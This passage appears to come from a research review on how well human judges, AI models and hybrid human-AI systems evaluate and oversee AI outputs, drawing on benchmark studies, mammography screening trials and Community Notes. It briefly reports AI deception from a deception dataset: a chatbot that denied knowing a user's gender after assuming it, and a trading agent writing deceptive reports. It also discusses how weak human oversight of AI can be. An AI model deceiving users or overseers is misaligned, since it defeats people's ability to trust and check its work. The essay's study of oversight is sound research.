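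Top-N left the committees about as accurate as before but much less useful as a check on the model. It cut the share of items on which people could correct Sonnet from 12.7% to 7.1%, and the oracle's score from 78.0% to 72.4%.

People lost more accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong than blind copying would explain. If they had copied Sonnet's answer on a random 31% of items, they would have made the same gain on the items it got right and would still have been right on about 25% of the items it got wrong, but they were right on only 20.6% of those.

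The other form of assistance used Gemini 3 Flash to split items into subtasks and fill in the answers it was confident about. People's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items Gemini got wrong and rose by 11.5 points on the items it got right. If they had simply copied Gemini often enough to produce that gain, their accuracy on its errors would have fallen to about 17%, so they did keep some independent judgment in this case.

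In one case, a chatbot answered a question about a user's demographic group in a way that assumed the user was male, then told the user that it had no information about their gender. The gold label was "deceptive", and all three unassisted raters agreed. Sonnet strongly favored "not deceptive" but listed "deceptive" as an alternative, and two of the three raters who saw its suggestions chose "not deceptive". Across Liar's Bench, the dataset this item came from, when the answer Sonnet favored was wrong and another on the list was right, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the right one.

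The comparison may make assistance look worse than it is, because on two of the datasets the models could search the web when tested alone but not when advising people. One of these was FACTS, a set of questions that need looking up, where Top-N lowered committee accuracy by 26.3 points. Without FACTS, Top-N would have raised overall accuracy by about a point.

The researchers also ran the conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people to them at random. They report two accidents that they had to repair before the comparison meant anything:

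- Leftover ratings from an earlier system had given the unassisted panels on FACTS about 7.3 votes per question, compared with roughly 3.2 for the assisted ones, which made unassisted people look better than they were.
- On CulturalBench, a set of questions about customs around the world, a program had silently thrown away 25.8% of the unassisted answers because of how people had typed them. It discarded only 0.08% of the answers in the subtask condition, whose interface constrained the format. That accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on this dataset.

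### Why better calibration did not produce better routing

Shi and colleagues tested routing in 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a measure of the model's confidence, a way of rescaling that measure, and a pairing of model and people. For each configuration, they used the routing rule that did best on the test items, which favors routing. Routing still scored an average of 0.3 points below the better single judge.

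This comparator is demanding because it uses hindsight to pick the better judge for each dataset. An organization facing a mixed stream of items would not know which judge to pick. One simple rule took the verdict of whichever side, the humans or the model, agreed more among its own votes. It scored 0.9 points higher than using Sonnet for all 3,163 test items, a statistically significant gain. But it required three people to judge every item, so it saved no labor.

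Rescaling made the models' confidence more accurate on average but, as usual, did little to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, which means many wrong verdicts had higher confidence than many right ones. Some wrong verdicts had the maximum confidence. On unsafe robot tasks, all five of Sonnet's samples agreed on the wrong answer in 39 cases that people judged correctly.

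Low model confidence is not always a good reason to ask a person, because items that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. Among CulturalBench items on which at most three of Sonnet's five samples agreed, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 33, and the reverse was true on 17. In a set of reasoning puzzles, among items with the same level of agreement, only people were right on 11 and only Sonnet was right on 17. Giving these low-confidence items to people would therefore have raised accuracy on CulturalBench but lowered it on the puzzles.

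Because the signal was so weak, the fitted rules mostly used the model's judgment. One rule always used Gemini's judgment, so it missed all 418 items on which people could have corrected Gemini.

Routing by subject did no better. Xu and colleagues had noticed that in one deception dataset, people caught social manipulation that the model missed, while the model caught suspicious links and code that people missed. Shi and colleagues wrote this and similar patterns into a prompt and asked GPT-5.4-mini to choose a judge based only on the question. People's strengths in one dataset poorly predicted their strengths in the next, and the resulting hybrid averaged 1.1 points below the model judge alone, gaining 4.6 points on Liar's Bench but losing 6.9 on CulturalBench.

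On CulturalBench, the number of answers Sonnet marked true was a better signal than confidence for when to use the human verdict. Judges mark each of four answers true or false, and 93% of the questions have exactly one true answer. When Sonnet marked several answers true and people disagreed with it, people were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. When it marked exactly one, Sonnet was right in 133 disagreements and people in 20. Using the human verdict whenever Sonnet marked several would have gained 73 items, or about 6 points, compared with 1.5 points from confidence routing. I would not consider this a strong result for hybrids, though.

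 A developer could probably get much of the same gain without any people, by telling the model how many true answers to expect.

### What an oracle score of 78% promises

The 78.0% is only a ceiling, and some of the corrections included in it are probably due to luck, which no router could exploit. Some of these likely come from Liar's Bench, which asks a yes/no question. On its test items, people scored 46.9%, Sonnet 46.6% and the oracle 61.5%, whereas an oracle choosing between two coin flips would score 75%. Results were similar on Attune, in which judges guess which of two chatbot replies a user preferred. People scored 46.1%, Sonnet 53.4% and the oracle 70.4%. These two datasets supply about a third of all the test items on which people were right and Sonnet was wrong.

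Not all of those corrections are luck. Some Liar's Bench items are reports by an AI trading agent that has received an insider tip. People correctly cleared 31 honest reports that Sonnet had flagged, and wrongly flagged only two that Sonnet had cleared. But in all four disagreements about deceptive reports, Sonnet correctly flagged the report and people cleared it. Sonnet seems to have a lower threshold for flagging reports, in which case the human advantage would shrink as deceptive reports became more common.

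The oracle score is more useful for comparing possible partners. Pairing Sonnet with the human committees gave an oracle score of 79.1% on the test items, compared with 74.9% for pairing it with Gemini. Gemini and the committees were almost equally accurate on their own (64.9% and 64.6%), so accuracy doesn't explain why the committees were the more promising partner, and some of their advantage may be luck.

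### Set against the fact-checking result

The study by Jain and colleagues, in which routing beat the model by 1.6 points, differs from the two later ones in almost every respect:

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Checking factual sentences | Eight varied datasets | Eight safety-related datasets |
| Model | Trained for the task, up to 50 samples | GPT-5-mini, 20 samples | Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, 5 samples |
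| People per item | About 5.5 | 3 to 5 | 3 |
| Model's lead over the human vote | 7.1 points | 19.0 points | 2.8 points (Sonnet) |
| Items used to set the cutoff | The test items | Separate items | Separate items |
| Routing compared with the better single judge | +1.6 points | +0.4 points | −0.3 points on average |

Setting the cutoff on the test items inflated the first result, but probably doesn't explain the whole contrast. The studies differ more in how people did on items where the model was unsure. On those items, the human majority beat the model by almost 11 points in the fact-checking study but trailed it by 2.5 points in the study by Xu and colleagues. More than half of the low-confidence items in the Xu study were reasoning puzzles or expert-level questions, which are much harder for a layperson with a search engine to settle than a doubtful date or name.

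The later studies, which both included questions from FACTS, support this. Xu and colleagues raised accuracy on these questions from 86.7% to 88.3% by routing with a cutoff set on other items. This is the same 1.6-point gain, but it amounts to only three answers out of 180. Shi and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Their best rule for combining Sonnet with unassisted people scored 86.2% on FACTS, significantly higher than Sonnet's 81.2%. Routing therefore seems to help on lookup tasks.

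However, Gemini alone scored 89.2% on the same questions, and adding human raters improved its score by at most 0.4 points. A company using Sonnet would have gained more by switching models than by hiring raters. Comparing a hybrid with the better of human and model is therefore fair only if the model is the best one the company could use.

Judgments can also be pooled instead of routed. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Pooled diagnoses from people and models were more accurate than those of either alone, because the two made different kinds of errors. Pooling may suit diagnosis better than yes/no oversight. A case has many possible diagnoses, so two judges who independently name the same one are probably right, whereas a person and a model who disagree about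 a yes/no question leave a tie. Adding a model to a group of doctors also makes the group larger, so the fair comparison is with adding another doctor.

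## How time, tools, training and recruitment move the human score

When a paper claims that a model beats humans, readers usually can't find out how the humans worked. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the papers behind 101 tests in which models answer questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human score. Among the 49 that did, 28 didn't say how many people took part, only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the original experiments may have been careful, but nobody can repeat them from the reports.

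Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a developer should also explain how the experimenters got people to perform well and how the human test differed from the model's. A developer with no human score should explain why and offer another comparison. The standard also covers the model's test, including the exact model version, the prompting method, any active safeguards and the number of runs. But it applies only to reporting, so a developer could meet it by fully describing an unfair comparison.

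*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none.

Even a change of answer format can affect the human score considerably. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols into an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic. A human score from the multiple-choice version would probably be too high a baseline for the open-ended one. Kang and colleagues measured a similar effect by asking the same image questions with two options and with the original set of up to five. Human accuracy in their easiest condition was 73.6% with two options and 57.8% with the full set. Most of that drop comes from fewer lucky guesses, since people covered 47%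 of the distance from chance to a perfect score with two options and about 44% with the full set.

### Time to look, and something to look for

In the main experiment, Kang and colleagues varied how long people saw each image and whether they read the question first. Every question had two options, so guessing would score 50%.

| Time with the image | Question shown only afterward | Question also shown first |
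|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| As long as the person liked | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Of the 20 models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the people in the top left cell, but only six beat those in the bottom right. Whether the other seven of those 13 were "better than humans" therefore depended on details that almost no paper reports. Image size mattered much less, as changing the width from 2.5 to 6.7 inches moved human accuracy by only 2.7 points.

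Reading the question first added 5.2 points when people had time to search the image, but only 1.8 when they didn't. So if the human judges in a study were rushed, a reader can't correct their score by adding a fixed number of points, because the right correction depends on what the judges knew to look for.

Kang and colleagues recommend the bottom right condition as the standard, since it most resembles how researchers test models. The brief glimpse is instead useful for creating a weak human judge on purpose. Six of the models process the image before they receive the question. These tended to miss the same items as people who had only glimpsed the image, though the overlap was about what their accuracy alone would predict. Models that process the image and question together shared more errors with people who had taken their time, and this overlap was greater than accuracy alone would predict.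 Giving human reviewers more time may therefore make them more accurate but make their remaining mistakes more like the model's, which matters to anyone planning a hybrid judge.

Unlimited time doesn't help people who lack a tool they need. The V\* test asks about tiny details in large images. Its creators reported a human accuracy of 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' participants, who saw each image at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in, scored only 60.6% in the easiest condition. The comparison is approximate because the question samples and answer formats differed, but those differences probably don't explain the whole 38-point gap. V\* and two other tests made up 30% of the questions but supplied 76% of the cases in which one of the stronger models was right and the human majority was wrong. Some of those models' lead over people may therefore come from the display. Someone who reviews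 an AI agent's code without being able to run it has a similar handicap, and a comparison should either remove it or report it.

### Six human scores for one task

Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, had people and models decide what "they" refers to in Reddit comments. The word can refer to several people, nobody in particular ("any expert worth their salt"), or one specific person ("our lawyer and their trainees"). Hartmann wanted to know whether models could replace student research assistants, so the choice of human participants mattered. All 73 were women aged 20 to 27, because earlier research suggested that young women would do best at this task.

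Seven were local students who had done well in linguistics classes. The rest came from Prolific, where 41 had listed "English language" as an area of expertise and 25 had not. The best model, Kimi K3 with web search, was right 94.5% of the time, and its lead depends on which human figure it is set against:

| Human figure | Accuracy | Model's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, self-declared experts | 68.5% | 26.0 |
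| Prolific, non-experts | 69.0% | 25.5 |
| 20 people selected for performance | 78.5% | 16.0 |
| Local students | 80.8% | 13.7 |
| Majority vote of the students and self-declared experts | 86.2% | 8.3 |
| Best single person | 95.7% | −1.2 |

Declaring expertise made no difference, probably because people on Prolific didn't take "English language" to mean linguistics. The students scored 12 points higher than the native speakers on Prolific, even though English was the students' second language. But with only seven students, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Two of the students had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which gave them some preparation.

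Luck can't explain all of the 95.7%, even though it was the highest of 73 scores. Each person judged only 48 comments, but if everyone had an underlying accuracy of 70%, the best of the 73 would be expected to score about 86%, almost ten points below this student's score. On the comments she judged, the best model scored 89.9%. An organization that could find and keep such a person might well have a better judge than any of the models, though it would need to test the person on new items to confirm the choice.

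#### Filtering people

Hartmann selected the 20 people from the 48 students and self-declared experts by first removing anyone who did worse than chance on comments that require reading the surrounding Reddit thread, then keeping the more accurate half of the rest. Each person had only four such comments, so someone who gets 60% of them right in the long run would fail the first step about 18% of the time through bad luck. The second step inflates the selected people's scores because it chooses them using the same answers that are then scored. Khan and colleagues avoided that problem by filtering their debate judges before the main test.

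The filter also removed five of the seven students. Even if the two students who remained both scored 95.7%, the other five must have averaged about 75%, so a filter meant to remove inattentive people excluded some fairly good judges.

This also affects the cost comparison. The self-declared experts cost $40.98 per 100 comments. Hartmann raises this to $93.33 because only 18 of the 41 experts passed the filter, and concludes that the students, at $68.75, were the cheaper source of usable answers. But the students' figure counts the answers from all seven students. If only the answers from the two who passed the filter count as usable, the students cost about $241 per 100.

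Some of the people's mistakes came from the instructions, which classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural. Many participants treated them as generic, which fits the study's own definition of generic, and Hartmann has since revised the categories. Accepting "generic" for the three affected comments would raise the selected group's average from 78.5% to 79.7%. The models followed the rule as written and were marked correct. The mix of comments made a bigger difference. The test had roughly equal numbers of the three kinds of "they", but most uses in ordinary text are plural, and the best model always got plural uses right. If the three kinds appeared as often as they do in ordinary text, Hartmann estimates that the model would score 98.6% and the selected people 92.3%, which would cut the model's lead from 16 points to about six.

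### Choosing and preparing the model

Choosing which models to test and how to prompt them is also a form of recruitment. Kimi K3's 94.5% is the best result from more than 40 combinations of model and prompt. On a test of this size, a score near 94% has a standard error of about two points, so the top result probably reflects some luck, as the best person's did. Kang and colleagues were more cautious and averaged each model's accuracy over up to five prompt wordings. The best wording is relevant to a buyer who plans to tune prompts, provided that someone chooses it on separate items. In that case, the human instructions should also get a pilot and a revision.

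Hartmann's participants practiced on ten example comments that the models never saw, while the models had more freedom in how they could use the Reddit threads. This freedom didn't reliably help GPT-5, which scored 90.7% without the threads, 93.1% when it could ask for them, and 89.7% when it could freely use a link. With the link, it looked up 106 comments, but Hartmann judged that only 28 of them needed it. A tool can distract a judge, so an experimenter who wants the model's best score has to test it with and without each tool.

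Training for the task can matter more than any prompt. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the model had learned from skilled raters' demonstrations, while the people had a short tutorial. The closest human equivalent to the model's training would be practice in which raters see the right answer after each verdict.

### How researchers estimated a human score for judging proposals

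There is no answer key for which research proposal is better, so the gold labels and the human score both have to come from people. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience to rate 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each proposal alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

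The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference is the gold label. To estimate human accuracy, Baig and colleagues randomly drew one score for each proposal from the two people who had not discussed it with that researcher. The proposal the researcher preferred had the higher score 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the right proposal 60% of the time, and most of the other models did no better than chance.

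The 77% often comes from comparing one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second, so it is not the accuracy of any one person. Some people score more harshly than others, which probably makes human judgment look worse than it is. Where the same outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but only 50 of the pairs allow this check.

Other choices favored the human judges. Their 77% score excludes ties and covers 85 of the 92 pairs, while the models had to choose in all 92. If the other seven pairs were ties and each counted as half correct, the human score would be about 75%. More importantly, the test contains only pairs of proposals that some researcher found easy to tell apart. Before discussion, and with no filter for confidence, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Keeping only judgments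 held with strong confidence after discussion raised agreement to 68%, and requiring a two-point gap raised it further. Baig and colleagues needed such filters to get labels worth matching, and they checked the filters by how much they improved human agreement. They did not similarly select pairs that models found clear. This bias is the opposite of the one in the study by Shi and colleagues, who kept datasets on which a model did badly.

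#### What the models had to work with

A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, an online forum, objected that the human judges had discussed their verdicts and the models had not. The reply defended giving models more reasoning instead of a staged discussion, but granted that it would be fairer to describe the winners as pairs of researchers who had discussed their verdicts. That description is narrower than the post's conclusion that models trail expert human researchers.

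Another reader thought that both sides had too little to work with. The schedule supports this for the people, since it comes to about six minutes alone and four in discussion for each proposal. For the models, resources and instructions changed the result a good deal, as Baig and colleagues show:

- Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting and 60% at its highest. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.
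- Without the scoring guide that the researchers had used, Fable 5 scored 46%.
- With the guide and examples of past ratings, Kimi K3 reached 66%, above Fable 5's headline score. The examples made Opus 5 worse, and models often used them to work out which techniques particular researchers liked.
- When it scored proposals one at a time, Fable 5 reached 58%. This is the closest match to the way the human 77% came about, although the researchers saw three proposals together.

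Much of Fable 5's deficit comes from the 18 of 92 pairs in which both proposals answered the same prompt, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has tested for. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs, which implies that it got only about four of the 18 right. The guide told judges not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but the models did so anyway. Removing the prompt raised models' accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 points.

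Human agreement on pairs from different prompts was 79%, measured on a somewhat larger set before the final selection. The gap between people and Fable 5 on this type of pair is about ten points, which could be due to chance because there are so few pairs. The overall gap of 17 points is better supported, but it is partly due to a prompting problem that a developer could fix.

### The best expert against the average run

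Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found the opposite result for a different skill with a similar name, the ability to do research. In their test, a person or model proposes a machine learning experiment, a separate AI agent codes and runs it, and the person or model reads the results and proposes the next one. Each attempt at one of the eight tasks could last up to 120 hours overall and use up to 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

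At least two paid experts attempted each task, with 24 experts in all, or three per task on average. The human baseline is the best attempt at each task, while the models' results are averages of six runs per task. If three experts are equally skilled and differ only by luck, the best of them will score about 0.85 standard deviations above their average. The experts also had between 4 and 16 paid hours to read up on the field beforehand, but they could not use AI to design or interpret experiments.

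Opus 5.5 won under these terms, matching the experts with 2.3 times less computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The baseline uses the best expert and the average run, so this is a stronger result than beating a typical expert.

The time budget still affects who scores higher. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved after the first 30 hours of computing, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. A 30-hour limit would therefore have cut off gains in fewer of GPT-5's runs, and would have hidden some of what a human or model that keeps improving for longer could do. Some comparisons are decided early in the budget. The experts matched the final score of o1, an older model, in less than three hours, about 7% of its computing time.

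Feedback may have helped the models as well. Both the experts and the models saw a score after each experiment, and researchers often don't have one in practice. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its computing efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. But the experts never worked without scores, so the lower figure overstates the model's disadvantage, and with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The best experts also judged results more carefully. They measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

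The results of the two tests are compatible, because a good experimenter who gets rapid feedback may still be a poor judge of untried proposals. The tests also use different models, and *TasteVal* defines success by a measured score while *TASTE* relies on a researcher's opinion. In a part of their work that comes closer to judging, Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments and asked them to predict the scores. The models have closed about half the gap between a baseline that assumes no change from the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. No people attempted this task. Giving it to experts would allow a comparison of research judgment in which the gold labels don't depend on anyone's taste.

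Anthropic also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to develop methods for reducing faults in models. The best methods from its AI agents outperformed theirs. Selecting the agents' best methods favors the AI, because the best of many attempts benefits from luck as well as skill. The result shows that the agents could produce a better method, but not that a typical agent outperforms a typical researcher.

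### Equal time, equal cost or best effort

Suppose that a company measures a reviewer and a model on the same items, with several levels of effort for each:

| Judge | Accuracy | Time per item | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer, quick look | 70% | 2 minutes | $2 |
| Reviewer, normal check | 80% | 10 minutes | $10 |
| Reviewer, full investigation | 90% | 1 hour | $60 |
| Model, short answer | 76% | Seconds | 1 cent |
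| Model, long reasoning with search | 85% | 5 minutes | $1 |
| Model, vote over ten such runs at once | 86% | 5 minutes | $10 |

The model leads by 16 points when its ten-run vote is compared with the human quick look, but people lead by 14 points when their full investigation is compared with the model's short answer. Each comparison is useful only if someone intends to use the judges that way.

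An equal-time comparison gives both sides the same deadline. The model leads by 6 points at both two minutes and ten minutes. This comparison is the right test when the job has a fixed deadline, for example if a judge has to approve an agent's next command before the agent can continue. It is a poor measure of efficiency, because many copies of a model can run in the same ten minutes, and because ten minutes of a specialist's time costs far more than ten minutes of a crowd worker's.

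In an equal-cost comparison, each side can spend the same amount of money in whatever way helps it most. The model leads by 15 points at $2 and by 6 at $10. This comparison suits a company with many routine items and a fixed budget. The human cost should include recruitment, training and pay for people whose answers the company discards, and the model cost should include failed runs and prompt tuning.

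Few experiments spend the same amount on humans and models. In *TasteVal*, an expert attempt cost $9,123 on average and an Opus 5.5 run cost $282, so the money for one expert attempt would have paid for 32 runs. Spending that much on the model might have improved its results further, but probably not 32-fold. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its cost rose by 53% and its estimated efficiency by 38%, though the data are also compatible with no gain in efficiency. In *TASTE*, ten minutes of a researcher's time would cost about $20 at the hourly rate Jaffe and Sherburn used. The models wrote a few thousand words or less per verdict, which costs a small fraction of that. An equal-cost version could add web search and many more samples, though most of the models showed no consistent gain from extra reasoning.

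In a best-effort comparison, where each side gets the best people or models, tools and preparation available, the reviewer wins by 4 points. Spending $60 on every item would be far too expensive for routine checks but cheap for deciding whether a model is safe to release. Best effort is also the right standard for claims about what a judge cannot do. Crowd workers' failures after two minutes don't prove that people can no longer check an AI system's work, nor does a short answer from a model that wasn't carefully prompted prove that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

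The same accounting applies to hybrids. If the reviewer spends ten minutes on each item with the model's long answer available, each item costs $11. The company should compare the hybrid's result with what either judge alone could achieve for $11, including by giving the reviewer more time or adding a second reviewer.

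## Judges at work: cancer screening and Community Notes

Screening healthy women for breast cancer is much like reviewing an AI agent's logs for sabotage. Radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most of them cancer-free, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate in North America at three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened. Attention can lapse over a long run of healthy images, and a missed cancer can be fatal, whereas a mistake in a laboratory test harms nobody. The right answer may not be known for two years, or ever. Few experiments reproduce these conditions, so working programs are a useful check on laboratory results.

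### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in which people searched for a target that was sometimes absent. They missed 7% of targets when the target appeared half the time, 16% when it appeared 10% of the time, and 30% when it appeared 1% of the time.

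In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing a planted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 planted cases in a laboratory session.

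| Setting | Share of cases with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |

All six radiologists in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed.

The usual explanation is that people raise their threshold when targets are rare. This fits the clinic results, where readers flagged a smaller share of healthy cases, although the difference was not statistically significant. But under the equal-spread normal model, readers who distinguished cancers from healthy cases as well as in the laboratory and flagged 20% of healthy cases would have missed only about 17% of cancers. The rest of the increase in missed cancers could be due to chance, since there were only 50 cancers, or radiologists may also stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing.

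The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the share of cancers. Evans and colleagues point out that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, so a lack of effort in the laboratory can't explain the result.

The prevalence effect can reverse the result of comparing radiologists with a model. A model that scores each image separately is unaffected by how many healthy images came before. If it missed 20% of these cancers and flagged about as many healthy cases as the radiologists did, it would look worse than them in the laboratory but better in the clinic.

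### The same radiologists in the laboratory and the clinic

Laboratory tests can make people look worse than they do at work. For *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms that they had judged in the clinic, mixed with cases that were new to them. The radiologists did significantly better in the clinic, and their scores there also varied less between radiologists. A laboratory test can therefore exaggerate the differences between human judges as well as misstate their average performance.

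Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, note that in earlier studies where readers did better in the clinic than in the laboratory, some readers had the advantage of computer-aided detection or additional images only in the clinic. In their own study, ten Australian readers reread 200 of their past cases under closely matched conditions. Their median scores were somewhat higher on the retest, and Soh and colleagues suspect that test conditions inflate the share of cancers readers find.

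The choice of cases could produce the same pattern. Each set was designed to contain ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, which fixed the clinical detection rate at about 50%. Most readers probably find more than half of cancers in ordinary work, so regression to the mean alone could raise their scores on a retest.

The readers' verdicts on individual cases were fairly stable. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between their verdicts in the clinic and in the laboratory retests was 0.69 to 0.73. When other experts read one set twice under identical conditions, agreement between their two readings was 0.77, so much of the disagreement between clinic and laboratory may be ordinary human inconsistency.

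### A randomized trial of a hybrid judge

The MASAI trial in Sweden compared a hybrid judge with human judges in real breast cancer screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and first full results. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

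The radiologists could see the score from the start. For mammograms scoring 8 or more, they could also turn on marks showing suspicious areas after reading the image without them. The hybrid therefore combined assistance with routing, which set how many people read each image.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, on cancers that appeared after screening. The counts of these cancers below are calculated from the published rates.

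| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | About 82 | About 93 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The hybrid found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. This is strong evidence for the hybrid, because random assignment gave both groups a similar mix of women and the same 16 radiologists read for both. However, the radiologists knew which group each woman was in.

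The trial mainly tested whether the AI-supported group would have more cancers between screenings. Its rate was 12% lower, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. This result met the trial's standard, which allowed an increase of up to 20%, but did not show that the hybrid reduced these cancers.

#### Cancers that nobody has found yet

The two groups should have had about the same number of cancers, but doctors found about 420 in the AI-supported group and 355 in the control group. Chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. The control group probably has many cancers like the extra 65 that will surface later. If it had 420 in total, its radiologists found 62% of them rather than 73.8%.

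Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring, but 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were of the lowest grade. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of harmless cancers. Finding more cancers is good evidence of a better judge, but it does not show that patients benefit.

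Cancers found between screenings are also imperfect evidence of a judge's mistakes. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 women with such cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in only 31% of the cases, and no radiologist could fairly have been expected to find the cancer in the rest.

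#### The hybrid and the model alone

MASAI had no group in which the model decided alone, so it can't show whether the hybrid was more accurate than the model. The model gave its top score to 3,800 women. Recalling all of them would have caused at least 3,380 false alarms, over four times as many as the hybrid caused. But the researchers used the top score to decide who needed a second reader, and a stricter threshold for recall might have done much better.

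The trial could not easily have tested a stricter threshold afterward, because the radiologists' decisions determined which women had immediate follow-up tests. The model marked 655 women as extra-high risk. Radiologists recalled 38.9% of them, and the rest had no immediate follow-up tests. If one of those women had cancer, the model's flag would still count as a false alarm unless the cancer was found within about two years. The same problem arises in AI oversight when people investigate only the sessions that a monitor flags.

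Older records have this problem too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* reports that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening in Norway and 45.0% of those found between screenings. By definition, the Norwegian radiologists detected 100% of the first group and 0% of the second, because their verdicts determined which group each cancer fell into. The 45.0% figure suggests that the model can detect some cancers radiologists miss, but neither of the model's figures fairly ranks it against the radiologists.

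MASAI also doesn't separate the effects of the hybrid's parts. Hernström and colleagues wanted the risk scores to exploit the prevalence effect, making radiologists more alert with high-risk images and less inclined to raise false alarms with low-risk ones. The marks or the extra practice with AI could also explain the gain. Among the first 80,033 women, the hybrid found about 20% more cancers than the control group. The published figures imply that it found about 60% more among the remaining women, which may reflect learning but could also be chance.

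### Raters who choose their own posts

Radiologists have to judge every image they are given, but Community Notes volunteers on X choose what to work on. They write notes correcting misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note publicly only if volunteers who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, examined whether volunteers avoid posts that are hard to check. They had 382 people from Prolific rate how hard it would be to check the claims in 2,250 posts about vaccines, with two people assigned to each post. Someone had proposed a note for every post in the sample. Public notes appeared on 5.0% of the posts judged hardest to check and 9.3% of those judged easiest. Each additional point on the five-point difficulty scale was associated with about 6.5 fewer ratings on a post's leading note. Leading notes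 received 69 ratings on average.

Wack and colleagues conclude that volunteers avoid the effort. People wrote about as many notes for hard posts as for easy ones, and raters were no more likely to call the notes on hard posts incorrect or biased. But the sample includes only posts with at least one note, so it doesn't show how many hard posts got none. Notes that X displays publicly may also attract more ratings, so part of the gap in ratings could be a result of notes not being displayed, rather than the cause.

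People rated how difficult each post was, and the researchers used models to check those ratings. GPT-4.1 searched the web to verify each post's claims, and GPT-5 took over when GPT-4.1's confidence was low. Checking took an average of 77 seconds for the hardest third of posts and 66 for the easiest, and the model's confidence was lower on harder posts. Harder posts also contained slightly more claims, which explains some of the extra time. These results are useful support for the ratings because the two people rating a post hardly agreed about its difficulty. Random disagreement of that kind would tend to hide a link between difficulty and public notes rather than create one.

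#### Comparing choosers with a model that rates everything

Volunteers who skip hard posts can appear more accurate than a model that is better at the job. Suppose 600 of 1,000 posts are easy and 400 are hard. Volunteers would be right on 90% of easy posts and 65% of hard ones, and a model on 90% and 75%. If the model rates every post but the volunteers rate only 500 easy posts and 100 hard ones, the volunteers score about 86% overall and the model 84%.

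| Posts counted | Volunteers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Each side's own rated posts | 85.8% | 84.0% |
| Only the 600 that volunteers rated | 85.8% | 87.5% |
| All 1,000, with unrated posts counted as errors | 51.5% | 84.0% |
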